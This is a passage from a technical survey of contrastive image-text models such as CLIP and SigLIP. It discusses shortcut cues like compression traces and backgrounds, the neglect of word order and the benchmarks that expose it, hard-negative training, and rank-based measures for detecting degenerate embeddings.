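In a supervised experiment on ImageNet, the researchers varied the share of the data that carries a reliable marker, which the planted-number experiments on captions held fixed. They assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings, recompressed a chosen share of its images with that setting, and gave the rest a random setting.

As the share of training images with class-specific compression rose, the network relied more on compression. Its accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed at first and fell noticeably only when the association was strong, while its accuracy on test images with the same class-specific compression rose. The small effect of a weak association is consistent with the loss calculation for partly marked batches, although this network learned from class labels rather than captions.

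Even weak associations can affect the features a network learns. In the original ImageNet, Cramér's V between class and JPEG setting is only 0.047. Yet JPEG compression was easier to detect from the features of a network trained on the original images than from those of a network trained after every image was given a random setting.

#### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion during training. The second adds a single linear layer to the output of a trained encoder. A classifier learns to predict an image's JPEG setting from the layer's output. The layer then learns to make the classifier fail, while keeping its output close to the original embedding and pushing apart images that share a setting. Training alternates between the classifier and the layer for ten rounds.

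The table gives the results for a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Guessing the compression at random would succeed about 17% of the time.

| Training | Compression predicted correctly | Class accuracy | Distraction by compression | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentation | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
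| Linear layer afterwards | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Both remedies greatly reduce distraction, and each lowers accuracy by about one point. The linear layer learned only from JPEG settings but also reduced distraction from resizing and cameras, so these traces seem to be related in the encoder's representations. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 study in which removing one shortcut made models rely more on others. That study examined visible cues, such as backgrounds and watermarks, which have less in common with one another.

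The linear layer also reduced the sensitivity of CLIP and SigLIP, and their recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. It often improved their accuracy on drawings, artistic renderings and corrupted photographs, but it sometimes hurt DINOv2, an image-only model that was already less sensitive. The extra augmentation raised the supervised network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. That gain may have little to do with cameras, since training on grey images helps a network recognise sketches anyway.

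Replacing photographs with generated images doesn't solve the problem. A model trained on Stable Diffusion's pictures of ImageNet classes, all saved with the same JPEG settings, was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on the original photographs. Sensitivity to faint pixel patterns does have a use, since the networks in the same study that relied most on compression cues were better at telling generated images from real ones.

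### Backgrounds, companion objects and the choice of batch

Cows usually appear in fields and traffic lights in streets, so a model that matches captions to pictures by their backgrounds will be right most of the time, but wrong about a cow on a beach. Watermarks are a less obvious cue. Stojnić and colleagues cite a finding that LAION's pictures of cardboard boxes often have them.

UrbanCars tests whether models rely on accidental cues. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural background, along with a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object give eight groups, and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. A model that relies on the surroundings will do badly on pickups pasted onto city streets beside traffic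 lights.

Augmentation is a poor remedy for background cues because no simple distortion removes the background but keeps the object. Another option is to change which pairs share a batch. If every picture in a batch shows a field, the model can't use the field to find the right caption.

The source of the data can also be an accidental cue. Suppose a batch of 32,768 pairs comes from eight websites in equal parts, and each site has a recognisable style of picture and caption. A model that detects only the site narrows the choice to 4,096 captions and lowers its loss from 10.4 to 8.3. If all the pairs come from one site, detecting the site doesn't lower the loss.

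Doersch and colleagues used this principle in 2015. They rejected a task in which the network would identify a patch from a different photograph, because lighting and colour would reveal the answer. Instead, they had the network predict the relative positions of patches from the same photograph. Robinson and colleagues also support the principle with their result that an optimal encoder suppresses any feature an image always shares with its negatives.

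That theorem also implies a risk in using only single-source batches. If one site sells furniture and another shows birds, the encoders are never trained to tell a chair from a heron. Mixing in ordinary batches would keep some incentive to learn the difference, but it would also restore some of the incentive to detect the site. Batches from one shop will probably contain more false negatives too, such as ten photos of the same mug. Single-source batches also make the negatives harder in general, and training on harder negatives is a method in its own right.

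The way a batch is processed can also create a cue that isn't in the data. When Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR across many processors, both versions of an image went to the same processor. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations by their mean and variance, computed those statistics from only the images on that processor. The network could use the shared statistics to match the two versions without learning better features. Computing the mean and variance across all processors removed the cue.

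### Does scale remove these cues?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models recognise objects well enough to stop relying on backgrounds. It compared 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Besides UrbanCars, it used CelebA, in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender, since few of the blond people pictured are men. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how closely the models' ranking by size matches their ranking by accuracy. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

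| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicted ordinary accuracy well but barely predicted performance on UrbanCars. To rule out other differences, Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

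That average is weak evidence that larger models are worse. The comparisons overlap, since a group of four models yields six pairs, and the results vary widely. Three sizes of SigLIP2 with the same data and image resolution scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%, from smallest to largest. The worst-group score can also fall for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. For example, a model that labels too many cars as urban will score badly on some group of pickups regardless of the setting.

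Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both the background and the companion object agreed with the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. For the amount of training data, the correlation was nearly the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54). Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are mainly better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

The correlation between model size and UrbanCars performance also depends on the wording of the class descriptions. With a different set of 80 templates, it was 0.19 instead of 0.05. Size therefore seems to help a little, but far less than on ImageNet.

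Better data looks more promising, though the evidence for careful selection is mixed. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, scored 78.7%, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, scored 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the makers of DFNDR-2B did more than filter it, and the two groups of models differ in design. Other pairs of collections show no such gap. Models trained on DataComp-1B, which was filtered from a large web crawl by CLIP score, averaged 77.3% on ImageNet, against 54.0% for models trained on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered collection of the same size. Yet both groups averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars.

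## Why do image-text models neglect word order, and do harder negatives teach it?

Web data rarely contain pairs of captions that use the same words for different pictures, such as "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball". Filtering can remove a printed title or a camera trace from the data, but it can't add these comparisons. To tell the two captions apart, an encoder has to record which colour goes with which object, which researchers call attribute binding. A bag-of-words encoder records the words in a caption but not their order or grouping, so it gives both captions the same embedding.

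Giving the two captions the same embedding raises the loss only if both are in the same batch. If the other captions mention a wedding, a tractor and a bowl of soup, the words "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" are enough to identify the right caption. If the swapped caption is present too, the model can't distinguish it from the correct one, which adds $\ln 2=0.69$ to the loss for that image. If this happened to one image in a thousand, learning to bind colours to objects would lower the average loss by only 0.0007.

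### Early tests

In 2022, two benchmarks tested models on the missing comparisons. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four experts write the 400 examples in *Winoground*, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

A model gets a point on the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, and on the image score if it picks the right image for both captions. The group score requires both, so each of the two correct pairings must have a higher similarity than either of the wrong ones. This is true of 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four similarities, so a model that assigns similarities at random succeeds one time in six.

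| Winoground | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| VinVL, the best group score | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |

A model can score below chance if it gives one image a higher similarity to both captions, perhaps because that image is the clearer photograph. A strict bag-of-words model would get a text score of zero because it always gives the two captions the same score. CLIP scores above zero, so it has some sensitivity to word order, but not much.

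Winoground tests more than binding, however. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text.

ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) is larger and simpler. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built more than 50,000 test cases from existing annotated photographs. In some, a model must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Others swap two adjectives, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly in 63% of the relation cases and 62% of the attribute cases, where guessing would give 50%. When choosing between a COCO caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP picked the original 46% of the time, where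 guessing would give 20%.

Ordinary retrieval tests had not exposed this weakness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in COCO and Flickr30k, and most models found the right images nearly as often as before. Tran and Rossetto saw a similar pattern with 190 video-search queries in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025). Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords changed the results considerably, but shuffling those words had a smaller effect.

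### The bindings are there, but they don't line up

When a model picks the wrong caption, its encoders may have failed to record the binding, or they may have recorded it in ways that the dot product cannot match. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested each encoder separately to find out which explanation is correct.

They used computer-generated scenes with two objects. For each kind of object, they trained two linear probes to predict its colour or other attribute, one from the image embedding and one from the caption embedding. For instance, the cube probe must predict "red" for a red cube beside a blue ball, and "blue" if the colours are swapped. Each combination of object and attribute appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising combinations.

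| Scenes | Image probe | Caption probe | CLIP picks true over swapped caption | Same choice after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

In PUG:SPAR, an animal's position reveals part of the answer, because animals on the left are always blue or made of grass and those on the right are always red or made of stone. PUG:SPARE removes that cue, and the probes still work.

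Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to record only which attributes were present. On CLEVR, probes on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, which makes them a better baseline than the 12% expected from guessing. CLIP's embeddings hold much more binding information than this baseline for images, and somewhat more for captions. As the number of objects in a scene increased, caption probes stayed above 80%, while image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60%.

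In another test, a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings had to detect whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, even though the same colours and shapes are present with or without the red sphere. This is weaker evidence of binding than the probes, because exact counts could also give the answer. The number of red objects plus the number of spheres equals the total number of objects when the red sphere is absent, and is one higher than the total when it is present.

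The last column of the table shows results from testing whether the two encoders are misaligned. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders frozen and replaced the similarity $x\cdot y$ with $x\cdot(Ay)$, where $A$ is a square matrix that starts as the identity. They trained only $A$, using swapped captions as extra negatives. Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%. The probe weights show which directions encode each binding, and the cosine similarity between the image and caption probe weights rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

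So on these scenes, both of CLIP's encoders represent the fact that the cube is red, but along different directions. Ordinary training does little to align those directions, because matching images to captions seldom depends on that information.

The gain was smaller on photographs, where a matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy on ARO's attribute cases only from 63% to 69%. Either CLIP's embeddings of real photographs contain less information about which attribute belongs to which object, or one matrix cannot align all of it.

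### Teaching order with swapped captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' remedy, NegCLIP, puts the missing comparisons into the training batches:

1. For each caption, a program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, noun phrases or verb phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
2. For each image, the batch also gets one of its three nearest neighbours in the dataset, with that neighbour's true and swapped captions.
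3. Each image has to pick its own caption from all the true and swapped captions, so $N$ images face $2N$ captions.
4. Each true caption has to pick its own image as usual. Swapped captions skip this step because they have no matching image.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO this way and reported that its ARO accuracy rose from 63% to 81% for relations, from 62% to 71% for attributes and from 46% to 86% for COCO word order. They found no substantial loss in ordinary classification or retrieval.

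A swapped caption contains the same words as the true one. Robinson and colleagues proved that an optimal encoder suppresses features shared with every negative, so training only against swapped captions could teach the encoder to ignore which words a caption contains. NegCLIP reduces this risk by keeping ordinary captions in the batch, so the words still help with matching.

### Spotting the altered caption

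NegCLIP's design creates another shortcut. A swapped caption is never the correct match for any training image, so the text encoder can lower the loss by learning to recognise altered captions, whatever the image shows. Some altered captions, such as "The horse is drinking the grass", would be wrong for almost any photograph.

A dual encoder can use this knowledge even though its text encoder never sees the image. If $\mu_x$ is the average image embedding, the similarity of image $i$ and a caption $y$ splits into two parts:

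$$x_i\cdot y=\mu_x\cdot y+(x_i-\mu_x)\cdot y$$

The first part is the same for every image. If the text encoder lowers it by 0.05 for captions that look altered, their weight in the softmax falls by a factor of $e^5\approx148$ at CLIP's final temperature. The loss from a swapped caption that would otherwise be as similar to the image as the true one then drops from 0.69 to 0.007, even if the model hasn't learned which colour belongs to which object.

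In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that the benchmarks had the same flaw. They tested two models that read only text: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and another that rates its grammar. Each model chose the caption it rated higher. On 9 of 10 existing tasks, the better text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models they tested. The table shows five of those tasks, including two from CREPE and VL-CheckList, benchmarks that also alter captions by rule.

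| Task | Better text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, COCO word order | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |

Vera's 82.6% on attributes is also well above NegCLIP's 71%, so a high score on ARO doesn't show that a model has matched the words to the picture. But NegCLIP beat both text-only models on relations and word order, so these results don't prove that its gains came only from the shortcut.

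Winoground avoids this problem because each of its captions is right for one image and wrong for the other. A model that always picks the more plausible caption gets one of the two images wrong and earns no point on the text score.

#### Rebuilding the benchmark

Hsieh and colleagues wrote new alternatives for COCO captions in three stages. In the first, ChatGPT altered each caption by replacing, swapping or adding a detail, with instructions to keep the result sensible and fluent. In the second, people removed alternatives that were still true of the picture, such as one that changed "a child" to "a girl" when the child was a girl.

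In the last stage, Hsieh and colleagues balanced the remaining examples against both text-only models. For each example, they computed how much higher each model rated the true caption than the false one. They placed the examples on a grid according to these two differences, so that each cell had an opposite cell where both differences had the opposite sign. If one cell had 60 examples and its opposite had 20, they kept 20 from each. Vera and the grammar model do no better than guessing on the 7,512 examples that remain.

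The balancing covers only the text cues these two models detect, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that others may remain. They left out captions altered with "no" or "not" because those words alone identify the false caption.

They then retested NegCLIP, using both SugarCrepe and COCO captions altered in the older way:

| Model | Older swapped captions | SugarCrepe, swap | SugarCrepe, replace | SugarCrepe, add |
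|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6% | 63.3% | 80.8% | 75.1% |
| Fine-tuned on COCO, no hard negatives | 68.8% | 70.8% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuned on COCO with swapped captions | 94.5% | 76.2% | 85.5% | 86.6% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

Training with swapped captions raised scores by almost 26 points on the older test, but by only 5 on SugarCrepe's swaps and about 1 on each of its other two types. Much of NegCLIP's improvement over CLIP on SugarCrepe comes from ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, whose photographs the benchmark also uses. Another version, trained on captions with added negations, scored 99.5% on the older negation test, slightly above human performance, but did no better on SugarCrepe's swaps than the model trained without hard negatives.

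Harder negatives therefore teach some binding, but less than the early scores suggested. They can also make a model too sensitive to wording. Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, cite 2024 work in which models trained with harder negatives incorrectly ranked captions with the same meaning. A newer benchmark, SugarCrepe++, checks for this by giving each image two correct captions and requiring the model to score both higher than a false one.

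### Newer methods and their costs

Li, Huang and Tian's method, MACCO, hides the words for attributes and relations in a caption and trains a small network to recover them from the rest of the caption and the image. It also hides the matching regions of the image and reconstructs them with help from the caption. A bag of words is a poor basis for this task. For example, knowing that the picture contains something red and something blue is not enough to recover a hidden word for the cube's colour.

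| Test | CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | MACCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 58.7% | 64.3% | 73.1% |
| ARO, word order | 54.1% | 49.1% | 76.0% |
| SugarCrepe, relations | 68.8% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| SugarCrepe, attributes | 70.8% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| What's-up, spatial relations (41.7% by guessing) | 41.8% | 41.4% | 43.2% |

MACCO clearly improves accuracy on relations in SugarCrepe, but most of its gain on attributes also appears with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on spatial relations stays close to chance. MACCO uses no swapped captions, though its contrastive loss treats captions with hidden words as additional, milder negatives.

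CLIP's ARO relation score is 58.7% here, 63% in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' paper and 51.1% in Hsieh and colleagues', although all three scores are for a CLIP model of the same size and design. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore hard to interpret.

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) shorten the text instead. A model can easily match a long caption to its image from the caption's list of words, but a phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match this way because many pictures contain a couch and something red. Their method, C²LIP, uses standard language software to extract such phrases from captions, then trains SigLIP to match each image to all of its phrases as well as its full caption. Another loss uses each phrase to pick out relevant patches of the image. After training, the model runs exactly like SigLIP, with no extra computation.

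Pham and colleagues report the best results on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++ among comparable models, along with better retrieval and a modest drop on ImageNet. They attribute the drop to the narrower fine-tuning data and to a shift in focus from the main object towards the whole scene. Training on the phrases teaches the model which adjective belongs to which noun, but does not directly teach it whether the dog is chasing the cat or the reverse.

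*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that its method, CS-CLIP, scored 5.8 points higher than CLIP on a set of composition tests, 11.6 points higher at finding captions for images, and 9.0 points higher at finding images for captions. The retrieval gains partly reflect the training data, since CS-CLIP was trained on COCO, which was also one of the two retrieval tests. Average zero-shot accuracy on seven classification datasets fell from 63.6% with CLIP to 59.9% with CS-CLIP.

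Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map also slightly lowered classification accuracy, even though it left both encoders unchanged. A user who mainly classifies pictures of single objects may be better off with the original CLIP.

### Data, loss or comparison?

Researchers disagree about why these models neglect word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame training data that rarely contains similar captions with different meanings. Others blame a loss that doesn't reward binding, or an architecture that reduces each image and each caption to a single vector.

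#### More data and better data

Adding more pairs of the usual kind helps little. In Hsieh and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's smallest CLIP model, trained on 400 million pairs, scored 61.8% on swapped objects. A model 25 times larger, trained on 2 billion pairs, scored 62.2%. The data explanation predicts this, because a caption and its swapped version are not much more likely to share a batch when the random collection is larger.

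Hsieh and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on SugarCrepe. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) re-examined this link in 13 CLIP models. The correlation was 0.67, but it fell to 0.34 and was no longer statistically significant after controls for architecture and another encoder property. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a real link.

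Training with swapped captions as negatives makes a much larger difference. When Koishigarina and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP this way on CLEVR, it chose the true caption for every test scene. So neither the contrastive loss nor the dot product prevents binding in scenes this simple.

Creating the missing training data can cause new problems, as it did with negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes CLIP's failure to distinguish "a dog on the grass" from "a dog not on the grass" largely to the rarity of captions with negation. But after fine-tuning on synthetic negations, some of the models it tested collapsed and returned images unrelated to the query.

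#### The loss

The effects of the data and the loss are hard to separate, because InfoNCE rewards learning a distinction only if it is needed to match the images and captions in a batch. MACCO is a partial test because it adds other objectives while using roughly the same COCO pairs as ordinary fine-tuning. Its word-order score is 27 points higher, so the usual loss leaves information in the captions unused. Some of the advantage may come from recognising well-formed sentences, which ARO's word-order test rewards, but the 6-point lead on SugarCrepe's relations is harder to explain that way.

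#### One vector for each side

A single vector can represent binding, meaning which attributes belong to which objects. For example, "red cube", "blue ball", "blue cube" and "red ball" can each have their own direction, perpendicular to the others. A scene with a red cube and a blue ball then gets the vector $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$, as does its true caption, while the caption with the colors swapped gets $(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt2$. The scene's similarity is 1 with the true caption and 0 with the swapped one. However, this scheme needs a direction for every combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects, attributes and relations.

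Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to recover the links between nouns and adjectives from pooled image and caption vectors. This contradicts Pham and colleagues' claim that pooling an image or caption into one vector completely destroys those links. Pooling may still make the links harder to use, which would fit the image probes' falling accuracy in crowded scenes.

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, make the strongest case against comparing a single image vector with a single caption vector. They built BiSCoR-Ctrl, a benchmark of CLEVR scenes in which each example has two images and two captions, as in Winoground. They kept the models frozen and changed only how images and captions are compared. They cut each image into many overlapping crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white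 dog", and also kept the full caption. For each piece of text, they found the most similar crop, then averaged those similarities.

The table gives group scores, for which random scores would again reach 16.7%:

| Model and comparison | Average | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one vector each | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| CLIP, crops and phrases | 24.9% | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
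| Largest SigLIP 2, one vector each | 4.8% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Largest SigLIP 2, crops and phrases | 56.4% | 96.2% | 91.7% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

The gains on colour are large, but the parsing and cropping steps do much of the colour-object binding. The parser attaches "black" to "cat", and a tight crop shows a single object, so the encoders only have to recognise a black cat. Scores on size and quantity remain close to chance or below it. This makes sense for size, because a small ball fills its crop just as a large one does.

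Miranda and colleagues then trained a small transformer to learn the matching from the frozen encoders' patch and word vectors, without crops or a parser. It did as well as full fine-tuning on familiar kinds of retrieval and much better on BiSCoR-Ctrl. A similar transformer that received only the two pooled vectors did not improve composition, which suggests that the local information matters more than the extra computation.

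This seems to conflict with the success of Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map, which also receives only pooled vectors. But they trained and tested that map on the same kind of scene, whereas BiSCoR-Ctrl was designed to differ from the training data. Aligning pooled vectors may work only for scenes like those in training, while matching parts of the image to parts of the caption carries over to new ones.

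However, letting a model compare parts is not enough by itself. VinVL processes image regions and words together, yet its group score on Winoground was below chance. Joint processing also makes search slower. A dual encoder can compute every image's vector in advance and compare a query with each by a single dot product, but Miranda and colleagues' transformer has to run for every combination of query and image.

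## How can a degenerate solution be detected?

A model can match COCO's captions to its photographs without using word order, so retrieval scores on COCO did not reveal which models ignore it. Most other failures are hard to notice for the same reason. A solution that lowered the training loss will usually also pass a test that closely resembles the training task.

A lower training loss does not always mean a better model, even when there is no shortcut. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 models on CC12M, pairing each of five sizes of image encoder with each of six sizes of text encoder. A larger text encoder always gave a lower training loss. But with an image encoder of 86 million parameters, the average zero-shot score over 30 tasks was 38.2% with a text encoder of 37 million parameters and 37.0% with one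 of 145 million. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on the larger text encoder raised both the training loss and the score, which reached 39.3%.

On COCO and Flickr30k, which the models had not trained on, the loss did rise when the text encoder was too large. A held-out loss can therefore reveal overfitting, but not a cue that the held-out pairs share with the training pairs. For example, if a museum sets aside every tenth painting for testing, the test photographs will have accession numbers, just as the training photographs do. Bleeker and colleagues' models got perfect scores on a test set that shared a cue with the training set in this way.

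### Counting dimensions

Collapse is the easiest failure to detect because the test requires only the embeddings, without labels. The tester embeds $N$ images, subtracts the mean embedding from each, stacks the results as rows of a matrix $Z$ and computes its singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ Each singular value corresponds to one of a set of perpendicular directions. The variance of the embeddings along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k^2/(N-1)$, and the list of these variances is the covariance spectrum. In complete collapse all the variances are zero, and in dimensional collapse a few are large and the rest are close to zero.

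Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, summarise the singular values in one number, the effective rank:

$$\text{RankMe}(Z)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Adding a tiny constant to each share $p_k$ keeps the calculation numerically stable. Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 and give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18, even though the ordinary rank, which counts nonzero singular values, is still 4. Some researchers apply the formula to the variances instead, which would give 1.003 here, so effective ranks are comparable only if they are computed from the same quantity.

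Garrido and colleagues tested effective rank on 11 datasets and 110 image-only models trained with five methods. Among models trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank usually did better on linear probes. Choosing settings such as the temperature by the highest effective rank, instead of with labelled images, lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. About 25,600 images were enough to estimate effective rank well.

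Their theoretical argument is that a linear probe cannot add dimensions. If the embeddings have rank $R$, the probe's outputs have rank at most $R+1$, which limits how closely they can fit a target of higher rank. This limit concerns squared error, and a classifier can be accurate without a close fit. If classes occupy separate arcs of a circle, a linear classifier can separate any number of them in two dimensions. A low effective rank is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the embeddings are useless.

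#### Where rank fails as a guide

A high effective rank guarantees even less. Garrido and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, mention degenerate solutions at full rank, and advise against using it to compare different training methods. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that it can also be unreliable for comparing models trained with the same method. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. I-JEPA and data2vec train a network to predict the representation of hidden parts of its input, which was always an image in these tests.

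| Training method | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 passes | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| I-JEPA, settings on a grid | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.84 |

LiDAR gives more weight to dimensions that help with the training task. It treats each image as a class whose members are distorted versions of that image. It then computes the effective rank from the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\Sigma_b\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance between class averages and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance within classes. A direction gets little weight if two versions of one image differ along it as much as two different images do.

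This helps against directions filled with noise, but not against a shortcut. A planted number stays the same in every version of an image and differs between images, so LiDAR gives it a high weight. Thilak and colleagues also report cases where LiDAR correlated negatively with accuracy, mainly for VICReg with high-dimensional embeddings. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, a 2026 study of 108 small language models, similarly found that the effective rank of the output matrix helped predict performance but did not determine it.

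Zero-shot classification also depends on how close captions are to their images, which the rank of the image embeddings does not measure. Char and colleagues predicted their models' zero-shot scores from the alignment of pairs and the uniformity of the image embeddings. For models left out of the fit, the two measures explained 81% of the variation in scores when computed on COCO and 88% when computed on Flickr30k. The predictions were less reliable for an encoder size not included in the fit. When the researchers left out all models with the largest image encoder, they predicted a decline in scores that did not occur.

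### The quiet dimensions of CLIP

In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) examined the whole spectrum of six trained models. They computed one covariance matrix from about 1.45 million images and another from a million captions, scaled each to a total variance of 1, and averaged the two. The variances along the averaged matrix's eigenvectors, sorted from largest to smallest, decline gradually and then drop sharply. They set the cutoff where the drop begins, at about $10^{-3.6}$, or 0.00025 of the total variance, and classified every direction with less variance than that as noise.

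To test whether these directions matter, they removed them from the embeddings and measured how often the right ImageNet class was among the model's top five predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random.

| Model | Dimensions | Below the cutoff | All dimensions kept | Low-variance ones removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 512 | 21 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
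| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 14 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 164 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 768 | 118 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 768 | 185 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 405 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

The random control is less demanding than it looks because, at the chosen cutoff, CLIP ViT-L/14's 164 low-variance directions hold at most 4% of the total variance, whereas 164 random directions hold about 21% on average. The result shows that ImageNet classification hardly depends on the low-variance directions, but other tasks might.

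Removing the directions also made images and their captions slightly more similar on average, by about 0.001 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.016 for SigLIP. This would happen if the directions encoded nothing that an image and its caption share, but also if they encoded details of the image that the caption leaves out, which some users may want.

The images with the largest components in CLIP ViT-L/14's low-variance directions were mostly placeholders for unavailable pictures. But when Grzywaczewski and colleagues included ImageNet in the covariance estimate, many images from Marvel films also ranked high. They suggest this is because ImageNet is older than the films. So "noise" may include real content that is rare in the sample, and a developer should test rare subjects before deleting these directions. The researchers also acknowledge that a single cutoff for all models may not be ideal.

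This spectrum does not show the modality gap because images and captions were centred separately. Detecting the gap requires a separate measure, such as the distance between the two centres.

### Full rank without content

Measures of spread do not show what the dimensions contain. Suppose the museum's encoders read only the accession number, use it to seed a random number generator, and scale the resulting 512-number vector to length one. A photograph and its caption have the same accession number, so they get the same vector.

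These encoders would pass every geometric test even though their embeddings contain no information about the paintings. Matching image and text embeddings coincide, so alignment is perfect and there is no modality gap. Uniformity is about −4, the value for an even spread. The effective rank is about 511 out of 512 with 25,600 images. The loss is practically zero in a CLIP-sized batch at a temperature of 0.01. LiDAR would also be high, because distorting a photograph doesn't change its embedding as long as its number stays legible.

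There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would learn such an elaborate code under InfoNCE alone, but a regulariser that rewards spread-out embeddings could push a shortcut towards one. When Kuhn and colleagues compared objectives, SIGReg spread one model's image embeddings over many dimensions that held almost no useful information.

### Probing for missing content

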